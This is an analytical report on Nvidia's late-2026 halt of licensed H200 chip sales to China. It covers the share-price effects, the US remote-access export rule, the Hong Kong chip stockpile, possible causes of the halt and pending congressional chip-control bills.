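Nvidia's shares rose on the evening Kress reported the halt, after a month of heavy losses. The licensed sales probably had little to do with the rise or the losses, given the timing and the sums involved. A US government rule filed the day before her report gave investors a bigger reason to worry about China. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia roughly five or six times as much as the halt.

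### The share price from 12 to 23 November

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned over his personal conduct, and its shares fell more than 12% in early trading. Oreskovic reported that by the afternoon of 17 November they had fallen more than 36% in a month. The drop on 12 November doesn't explain most of that decline. If the shares closed 12% lower that day, they still had to lose about 27% on the other days of the month.

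| Date and New York time | Latest news | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November, early trading | Huang's resignation | down more than 12% |
| 17 November, 4:38 p.m. | Written results and forecast, published at about 4:20 p.m. | up more than 2% after hours |
| 17 November, 6:49 p.m. | Earnings call, which began at 5 p.m. | up more than 4% after hours |
| 23 November, around the opening | Huang's reinstatement | up about 30% |

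The two times for 17 November come from the reports by Oreskovic and Wheatley, so the prices may be slightly older. After-hours trading is thinner than daytime trading, and its prices often don't last until the next morning.

Nvidia's shares moved most on 23 November, when its board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Brings Jensen Huang Back As CEO In Dramatic Reversal*, put the rise at 29%. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at more than 30% in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026), but it published the report two minutes after the New York market opened, so its figure was not based on a closing price. A 30% rise from their 17 November level would have left the shares about a sixth below their mid-October level.

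### Why the price can't isolate the China news

Nvidia said in its written release that the forecast excluded Data Center compute revenue from China. Investors learned of the $2.4 billion in sales and the halt only from Kress on the call, after the shares had already risen more than 2%. The shares then gained roughly two more percentage points over a period that included her remark, so there is no sign that investors sold because of it.

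That doesn't show they were indifferent. Economists usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's movement over a short period with the movement they would have expected given the wider market. The method works only if no other important news about the company comes out in the same period, and a great deal came out on 17 November. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls that morning. Huang said publicly that he was willing to return, and a few hours later the board's chair told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him, Kerravala reported.

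The higher growth forecast for fiscal 2028 also came out that day. Oreskovic's Fortune report, timestamped 4:38 p.m., included it, so investors probably had it before the call, unless Fortune updated the story without changing the time. According to Wheatley, one of investors' central questions that day was whether Nvidia would abandon its earlier forecast of 70% growth.

The halt's effect on Nvidia's share price was probably too small to detect. At the third quarter's pace, a year of licensed sales would bring in $9.6 billion, about 1.3% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028. The chips are also less profitable than Nvidia's average. An investor who had expected those sales to continue indefinitely might have valued the shares about 1% lower after the call, but one who had relied on Nvidia's forecasts would have had no reason to lower their valuation.

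Even the direction is uncertain. Some investors may have welcomed the halt, because it removed a business that had made Nvidia enemies in Washington.

The moves on 12 and 23 November are easier to explain, but they too reflect more than the change of leadership. Huang had long argued that the United States should keep a strong presence in the Chinese market, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), a Russian technology site's summary of a TechCrunch report. His departure could have lowered investors' hopes for sales to China, and his return could have raised them. President Trump publicly supported the reinstatement, which may have eased fears of a wider conflict with the government. Still, a 30% rise is more than 20 times the 1.3% of revenue at stake, so hopes for the H200 can't explain much of it.

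### The case that the lost sales matter little

The licensed sales were small compared with the growth in Nvidia's other business. Revenue from hyperscale customers, the handful of companies with the largest cloud networks, rose 23% in the third quarter to $60 billion, according to Eastmoney's translation of the call. That increase of about $11 billion is more than a full year of licensed sales would have produced at $2.4 billion a quarter. The Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, about eight times as much as the Hopper chips sold to China.

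Those customers also seem able to use new systems quickly. Kerravala, a technology industry analyst, reported that hyperscale companies had brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had shown it could run without its founder in the short term but not yet who would set its direction.

Analysts also needed to raise their fourth-quarter estimates. The average estimate was $125.1 billion, according to Wheatley, while Nvidia's forecast range had a midpoint of $130 billion and a low end of $126.1 billion. An analyst who had expected another $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China could have removed them and still raised the total. If every analyst had included those sales, the average without them would have been $122.7 billion, which is $7.3 billion below Nvidia's midpoint.

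Nvidia also has plenty of cash to absorb the loss. Wraight (2026) reported in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* that the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter through dividends and share buybacks. That is nearly 12 times its $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed sales.

The weakest part of this case is the $9.6 billion figure, which assumes that sales would have stayed level. Sales had grown to at least 2.7 times their previous level in one quarter, and Washington was reportedly willing to let 10 Chinese companies buy up to 100,000 H200s each. At $30,000 per chip, a million H200s would cost $30 billion, or 4% of Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028 if it sold them all in one year. But China had its own restrictions on H200 imports, and its companies had bought less than a tenth of the allowance, so few investors could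 have counted on anything close to $30 billion.

### Chinese demand in foreign data centers

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting them in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, and using them over the internet. The data center's owner buys the chips, so Nvidia's revenue from them depends partly on Chinese customers it never invoices. The $2.4 billion excludes this offshore demand, some of which is for chips much newer than the H200.

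The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore rent out chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to import them.

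Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, though Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau confirmed the licence requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, after the withdrawal of other rules had left doubt about it.

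*AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that described giant data centers in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

Nvidia reportedly began to limit the business before the government did. It told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). That still allowed them to earn nearly half their revenue from Chinese customers. The government imposed a far stricter limit nine days later.

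### What the rule of 16 November requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip exports. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

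The rule is a licence requirement, though news reports often call it a ban, and the bureau promised to review applications case by case. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. China, including Hong Kong, is under such an embargo. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

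"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The bureau also uses this measure of computing speed in its chip limits. The threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 of the newer B200s, which would fill between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A Chinese company renting 10,000 H200s would be at about 13 times the threshold, and Reuters says several Chinese companies obtained about that many this year. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because linked data centers that share work count as one.

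The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company or belongs to one. The bureau chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

| Who must act | What the rule requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters and resellers of chips | Check the data center's customers and their owners; get a licence if Chinese companies will receive computing above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
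| Data centers that start serving Chinese companies above the threshold | Get a licence for the change of use, even for chips they already have | 19 November 2026 |
| Data centers that already served them above the threshold | Get a licence to continue | within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Exporters to the five countries | Get a licence, or report the shipment if the recipient qualifies as a US company | 19 November 2026 |

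ServerNews reports that chip buyers will have to prove to the US authorities that they don't serve Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the duty as "robust due diligence". Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The two descriptions may differ little in practice, since an exporter will probably ask each data center for written assurances before shipping.

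Several exceptions limit the effect on Nvidia. The rule on remote access does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. Chinese retailers and social media companies run some of the world's largest, so part of their foreign computing may continue without a licence. But a customer can also use the same chips to train a chatbot, and the data center's owner may struggle to tell which the customer is doing.

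The exemption for US companies in the five countries applies only if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions, and it does not cover the remote-access requirement. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips to Malaysia for its own use but would need a licence to rent 1,000 H200s there to a Chinese company for AI training.

Shipments on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive, subject to conditions. Morrison Foerster also notes that the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule is "interim final", meaning it applies immediately but the bureau can still revise it after reading the comments.

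Chinese companies can also still legally build data centers in the United States and use the Nvidia chips in them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). If offshore demand moved to the United States, Nvidia would keep the sales.

### Jefferies' estimate of the loss

Jefferies expected the rule to reduce Nvidia's Data Center revenue next year by between $44 billion and $62 billion. ServerNews took the figure from TechCrunch, which reported it on 17 November. ServerNews does not say whether "next year" means calendar 2027 or Nvidia's fiscal 2028, but the two overlap by 11 months. It also does not explain how Jefferies made the estimate, which matters more. Jefferies may have counted only chips for Chinese renters, or also sales to other customers in the five countries, and it may or may not have subtracted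 sales Nvidia could make elsewhere.

The table compares the estimate with other measures of Nvidia's China-related business. The fiscal 2027 total of about $424 billion uses the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast.

| Measure | Amount, $ billion | Share of fiscal 2027 revenue | Share of fiscal 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales at the third quarter's annual rate | 9.6 | 2% | 1% |
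| Jefferies' low estimate | 44 | 10% | 6% |
| Jefferies' high estimate | 62 | 15% | 8% |
| A fifth of fiscal 2027 revenue | 85 | 20% | 11% |

Jefferies' range is 4.6 to 6.5 times the annual rate of licensed sales. If Nvidia lost that much from the $741 billion it expects in fiscal 2028, its revenue would grow by 60% to 64% instead of 75%. The loss would be two to three times the amount by which Nvidia had just raised its forecast.

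In physical terms the estimate is large but possible. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, it comes to about 0.9 to 1.2 million chips. If each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, Chinese companies would have to rent around 2 gigawatts of new capacity abroad in a year. (The price and the power use are rough assumptions, and both vary between systems.)

The rule seems to have affected orders quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks put loans for related projects on hold.

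Most of this might not appear in Nvidia's fourth-quarter revenue. When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, it can usually record the sale before the finished server reaches a data center. A server maker with undelivered stock would probably order less or sell the stock to someone else, so the effect on Nvidia would come later. The 17 February deadline for existing data centers also falls after the fourth quarter ends.

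### Whether a fifth of revenue comes from Chinese demand

ServerNews also mentions unattributed estimates that up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue depends on demand linked to China. Twenty percent would be about $85 billion in fiscal 2027, well above Jefferies' range. Both estimates could be right if much of the demand were exempt from the rule, or if Jefferies assumed the bureau would grant many licences.

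Nvidia's breakdown of its customers makes 20% look high. A fifth of third-quarter revenue is $23 billion. Hyperscale companies bought $60 billion of Data Center products that quarter, and the other $47 billion came from a group that includes smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and AI laboratories building their own data centers. If most offshore Chinese demand passes through smaller cloud companies, the 20% figure would require it to make up about half of that group's purchases. Jefferies' estimate is more plausible, since it works out at $11 billion to $15.5 billion a quarter, or between a quarter and a third of Nvidia's current revenue from that group. But Chinese companies also rent from American hyperscale companies abroad, so this comparison can't rule out the higher figure.

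Trade statistics give a much lower number. Nanos and colleagues found at least about $11 billion of probable AI servers in public trade data for 2026. According to their article, China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so if a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, only China counts it as trade between the two.

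The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at the average price. Servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. This is good evidence that many contained AI chips, but it can't show how many came from Nvidia.

Chinese demand could exceed $11 billion, because that figure mostly covers hardware that entered China and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest flow of restricted chips to China goes through the United States. They estimate the total that has reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. On the same rough assumptions about power and price as before, that is about 750,000 chips worth $38 billion. Nvidia presumably earned that money over several years, so it isn't evidence of a 20%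 share in any single year.

#### Why sales billed in Singapore don't settle it

To support the 20% claim, ServerNews says Nvidia's Singapore unit had revenue of $104 billion in 2025. Nvidia's total revenue was about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same period. If the $104 billion measured Chinese demand, China's share would be 48% rather than 20%, but nobody seems to believe it is that high.

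A sale has at least four locations: the buyer's headquarters, the billing address, the place where the chips arrive and the place where someone uses them. Suppose an American server maker has its bills sent to an office in Singapore. Nvidia's chips go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico, and the finished servers go to Texas. The revenue counts as Singaporean because of the billing address, although the chips were never there. If the server maker sends its next batch of servers to Malaysia, where a Chinese company rents them, the invoice looks the same.

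In fiscal 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Kress said in August 2025 that more than 99% of the Data Center compute revenue billed to Singapore came from US-based customers.

Her figure addresses the suspicion that Chinese companies were buying through Singapore under other names, but it doesn't measure their demand for chips in offshore data centers. A customer based in the United States can still build a data center in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. Nvidia's invoices would not show this, and Nvidia may have only its customer's word for who uses the chips. ServerNews reports that Nvidia has since stopped publishing the Singapore figures, which would have been a poor guide to Chinese demand anyway.

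### Whether other buyers will take the supply

Kress responded to the concern about the rule by arguing that it would not affect Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for advanced systems such as Vera Rubin. Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast the day after the government filed the rule, which was consistent with Kress's argument.

The argument could hold even if Jefferies is right about Chinese demand, because Nvidia's revenue depends on supply when customers want more than it can make. Suppose Nvidia can supply $741 billion of products in fiscal 2028 and customers want $800 billion. If the rule removed $44 billion of demand, the remaining $756 billion would still exceed supply and Nvidia would lose nothing. If it removed $62 billion, Nvidia would lose $3 billion. But if customers wanted $760 billion to begin with, Nvidia would lose $25 billion to $43 billion. Nvidia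 has not published an estimate of its unmet demand, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

The rental market suggests substantial unmet demand. Kress said every cloud company Nvidia serves was using its Nvidia chips at full capacity, and that the rental price of the B300, an advanced Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Those companies' cloud businesses had $2.5 trillion in outstanding orders, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. Offshore data centers for Chinese customers use the same chips as everyone else, so Nvidia could sell them to another buyer without redesigning them.

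But Chinese renters helped push those prices up. If they have to leave foreign data centers, the chips they were using will become available to others. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The rule could therefore reduce demand for new chips and add used ones to the supply, but Kress' argument accounts only for the lost demand.

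A waiting customer also needs buildings and power for the chips. Nvidia said on the call that it allocates supply mainly by whether a customer has these ready and has its funding in place. A cloud company with no spare electricity can't take over an order from Malaysia. Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, so a delay of even a few months in finding new buyers could leave it with expensive unsold stock.

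Kress is probably right for the next year. Nvidia expected supply to remain short until at least the end of its fiscal 2028, in January 2028, and it knows its order book better than any bank does. The loss could appear later, when supply catches up with demand and Nvidia needs more customers. By then, according to ServerNews, data centers that can't buy Nvidia's chips may have switched to other suppliers.

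## Competing explanations for the halt

Kress gave no reason for stopping the shipments. China may have refused to let enough of the chips in, the US government may have come to oppose the sales, or Nvidia's board may have decided the sales were no longer worthwhile. Beijing's import limits have the most evidence, but they were already in force while Nvidia was selling $2.4 billion of the chips, so they alone don't explain why the shipments stopped when they did.

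### Beijing's import limits

An H200 sale needs US permission for the chip to leave the United States and Chinese permission for it to enter mainland China. Washington gave its permission much more freely than Beijing. By May, Reuters had reported that Washington had approved 10 Chinese buyers. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that licences were reaching a broader group of companies while deliveries stayed negligible.

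Beijing loosened its own restrictions slightly over the summer. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Reuters summarises the report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

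The division probably protects Chinese chipmakers. Their chips can't yet match the H200, so it is hard to replace in training. Demand for inference grows with the number of users, so it can give a domestic chipmaker steady orders even if its chips are slower.

ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James reported in August that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, and Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

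| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US allowance, if all 10 buyers could take 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips reported in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Licensed sales in the third quarter | 60,000 to 96,000 (estimate) |
| Chips obtained by each of several internet companies | about 10,000 |

Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong can't power the chips. If each chip needed about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 600,000 of them would draw 900 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the city's peak electricity demand.

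Chinese companies clearly wanted more Hopper chips. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with US export limits. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter.

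Chinese restrictions had already helped keep H20 sales close to zero in late 2025, despite US licences. ServerNews reports that China, wanting to support domestic manufacturers, had also refused most H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

The timing weakens this explanation. Beijing was stricter in the spring, when almost no H200s entered China, than in the autumn. Licensed sales rose sharply in the quarter when Beijing began admitting chips. Reuters did not report a new ban in November, and the two Chinese ministries it asked for comment did not respond.

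Nvidia's customers probably hadn't used up Beijing's quota either, if it was close to 200,000 chips. Licensed sales for the second and third quarters together were below $3.3 billion, or at most about 132,000 chips at $25,000 each. But "fewer than 200,000" could mean far fewer, so customers may have filled the quota.

The stockpile explains the timing better. If China kept taking about 80,000 chips a quarter, 600,000 would last nearly two years. Nvidia would have little reason to send more until Beijing let in the chips already in Hong Kong, so it could have stopped shipping without any new decision by either government.

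### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Reuters did not report who owns the stored chips. Knowing the owner would show who loses money if Beijing never lets them into China, and whether Nvidia still has most of the revenue to come.

Few of the stockpiled chips can be part of the $2.4 billion in sales. Even the high estimate of 96,000 chips sold equals only 16% of the stockpile, and some of those had gone on to the mainland. If five companies received 10,000 chips each at $30,000 per chip, those sales account for $1.5 billion. The remaining $0.9 billion would cover 30,000 stored chips, or 5% of the stockpile.

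Chinese customers therefore probably don't own most of the stockpile, which is worth $18 billion at $30,000 per chip.

Nvidia may own the chips. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, suggests this, though a company can also be stuck with chips because its customers won't collect them. If the chips followed the licensed route, the importer owed up to $4.5 billion in non-refundable tariffs. Nvidia is unlikely to have risked that much without firm orders or large deposits.

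Server makers and distributors are the other likely owners. If a Taiwanese company buys H200 boards from Nvidia and builds them into servers for ByteDance, Nvidia might count the sale as Taiwanese, which would put the chips in its revenue but not in the $2.4 billion. Some of the chips could well have been counted this way. If all 600,000 had been, they would have made up about 9% of Data Center revenue for the two quarters, and China would have been a far bigger business than Kress described.

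The chips also seem to have arrived very quickly. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Kessler told a congressional committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). If he was right, nearly all 600,000 chips arrived in the next 16 weeks, at about 37,000 a week, compared with about 6,000 a week for Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter.

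That gap is a reason to be cautious about the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous people. The total may include chips that reached Hong Kong without a US licence. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but small quantities would not explain a gap this large. Most likely Nvidia or middlemen own the bulk of the stockpile, and Chinese companies have paid in full for only a little of it.

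### Whether Washington withdrew its permission

There are no reports that Washington revoked or suspended an H200 licence or let one lapse. Bloomberg's article in the Deccan Chronicle and CBS News both describe Nvidia as stopping sales despite US approval. Reuters wrote on AsiaOne that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement, but it reported no change to the agreement.

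The Bureau of Industry and Security may have quietly withdrawn the licences, because licences are confidential and it can revise, suspend or revoke them without notice. They are less likely to have expired, because US export licences generally last four years and these were less than a year old. A licence also ends when the exporter has shipped the approved quantity, but even if all the chips in Hong Kong were licensed, the 10 buyers could still have ordered hundreds of thousands more.

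A withdrawal would also have reversed the bureau's own policy. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The government's 16 November rule on foreign data centers doesn't appear to restrict licensed sales, since exporters already needed a licence to send an H200 to China. It also took effect two days after Kress said the shipments had stopped. If anything, the rule should make Chinese companies want more H200s at home, because they stand to lose computing power abroad.

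The case for political pressure is stronger. According to ServerNews, Huang had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, and it angered people in Washington who wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. His resignation removed the arrangement's main advocate. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026), published the day before the earnings call, raised the prospect of a stricter policy while Congress debated its defence authorisation bill. Lawmakers can use that bill to impose export controls that the administration doesn't want.

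The administration may have been divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau that had hurried the H200 approvals, wrote the November rule, so control of chip policy may have been moving away from officials who favoured the sales. Someone in the government could have asked Nvidia to stop without changing any licences, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

### Whether Nvidia's board chose to stop

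On the morning of 17 November, hours before Kress reported the halt, Nvidia announced a permanent board committee, the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, to oversee its national security policies, export control compliance and global trade risks. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are the other members. It will meet at least once a quarter and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

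Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, as well as to the chief executive on daily operations. If they object to a sale, they can go to directors without going through the executive who wants to make the sale.

The committee probably didn't order the halt, since Nvidia announced the committee only that morning and the shipments had stopped by the afternoon. The full board could have ordered it earlier, but the announcement mentions neither China nor Hopper.

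Harvey Jones, the board's chair, spoke in similarly general terms. He said in the announcement that advanced chips and AI present "unprecedented challenges for national security" and that Nvidia had a responsibility to lead the industry in addressing them, and he told investors that national security was changing Nvidia's market. These remarks would be consistent with Nvidia having just given up the licensed sales, but also with its chips waiting for a Chinese import permit. The announcement's promise of closer engagement with the government is slightly stronger evidence that Nvidia gave up the sales, because it would find it easier to regain Washington's trust if it weren't selling H200s to China.

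It had reason to worry about that trust. Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls. Huang had resigned after scrutiny of his relationship with Megaspeed's former head. CBS News' *Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales* (2026) describes wider concern about Nvidia's sales practices with some Southeast Asian companies. Malaysia was also looking into whether Megaspeed had re-exported AI chips to China, according to a ServerNews headline.

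These suspicions are about chips that went to China without a licence, so they don't directly implicate the licensed sales. They could still have made those sales riskier for Nvidia, because it would have been certifying who would use its H200s while suspected of not knowing where its other chips had gone.

By taking that risk, Nvidia earned about 2% of its revenue, from chips that used scarce memory and had a below-average margin. The directors could have seen good business reasons to stop selling them even without a scandal.

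Nvidia was already becoming more cautious elsewhere. It had reportedly set its limits on foreign cloud companies' Chinese business about five days before Huang resigned. Nanos and colleagues also recount a halt in server shipments to Southeast Asia, which, if complete, would have gone further than the November rule required. If Nvidia was that cautious in Malaysia, it might well have been as cautious in China.

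There is less reason to think the board wanted to leave China altogether, because Kress did not announce an end to sales of the graphics cards that Chinese companies had ordered in much larger amounts.

Huang's return on 23 November helps to distinguish between these explanations, though only partly. *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board said input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk. If directors had stopped the shipments because of doubts about Huang, that reason disappeared six days after Kress reported the halt. They would still have had a reason to withhold shipments if they wanted to protect Nvidia from Congress and further smuggling allegations. Nanos and colleagues took this second view of Nvidia's position, writing on 4 December that Huang was back but "the status quo is not coming back". They expected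 more legislation, but were discussing US policy as a whole rather than the H200 in particular.

### How the explanations fit together

Beijing's limits and a decision by Nvidia's board could easily both have contributed to the halt. Beijing kept the sales small, so Nvidia lost little by giving them up, while the smuggling allegations made the sales harder to defend in Washington. This is probably the best explanation, though much of the evidence for the board's role is circumstantial.

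Informal pressure from Washington would be hard to distinguish from a free choice by the board, since the directors would be the ones responding to it. A revoked licence would have forced Nvidia to stop regardless of what Beijing or the board wanted, but this explanation has the least evidence.

The date of the last shipment would help distinguish between these explanations. If Nvidia stopped in October, the board can't have been reacting to Huang's resignation, and the full warehouses in Hong Kong become the more likely cause. If it stopped in the days after 12 November, the scandal looks more important.

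| Main cause | US licences | Chips in Hong Kong | Later shipments by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's import limits | Stay valid but partly unused | Wait there until Beijing admits them, or until the owners sell them elsewhere | Resume after Beijing approves larger imports and buyers have used up the stockpile |
| A change of policy in Washington | End, or become harder to get | May be stranded if the change covers chips already exported | Stay at zero even if Beijing approves imports |
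| A decision by Nvidia's board | Stay valid but unused | Buyers may still import those they own, while Nvidia looks for other customers for its own | Stay at zero until the board changes its mind, even if both governments allow sales |

Large-scale approval by Beijing would reveal the most about why sales stopped, but the stockpile in Hong Kong could delay that evidence. Chinese companies could receive hundreds of thousands of H200s from it before they needed another shipment.

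## The dispute over whether the halt serves American interests

Beijing was already keeping most H200s out, so at the third quarter's pace of sales, the halt denies China little computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers few new customers. Both effects would grow if Beijing let in more of the chips, and the dispute in Washington is largely about that possibility. Many lawmakers and Chinese officials spoke just after Huang resigned, days before Kress reported the halt, so they were reacting to chip sales in general.

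### The case for ending the sales

Opponents of the sales argue that because Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips, a licensed H200 lets a Chinese company do work it would otherwise have to delay or give up. Some of that work could help the Chinese military, a risk that is the main reason for the US controls, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

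David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued to senators in June that export controls help the United States keep its lead over China in technology (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei, like Huang, has a commercial interest in the question.

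The case for restricting sales has support from both parties in Congress. On 12 November Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he favoured limiting China's access to the chips and saw a "developing consensus" on it. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for strong safeguards the same day. He said the scandal cast a new light on Huang's opposition to export controls (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Three days later Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, urged Congress to tighten the controls before the end of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns*).

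When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Scott was talking mainly about smuggling, middlemen and remote access. Ending licensed sales stops none of these and could make smuggling more profitable.

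### What the defence bill would change

Congress is close to adding three chip bills to the annual defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Scott endorsed the package shortly before the December hearing. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

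| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on licensed H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | No ban, but Congress could probably stop individual licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Sales could continue, with closer tracking |
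| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China | None directly, but Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to replace the H200 |

The bill would not make the halt permanent. It would ban chips that Nvidia already can't sell to China and leave the H200 under case-by-case review. The 30-day window matters more for licensed sales, because Congress would have to learn of a licence to block it, and licence applications are now confidential.

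Republican lawmakers have complained about that lack of information. Representative Don Bacon said Congress had to find out what Nvidia had sent to China and whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had approved it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Scott's committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

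The package faces some resistance. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American industry. Faisal reports that Nvidia and the White House had worked a year earlier to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act.

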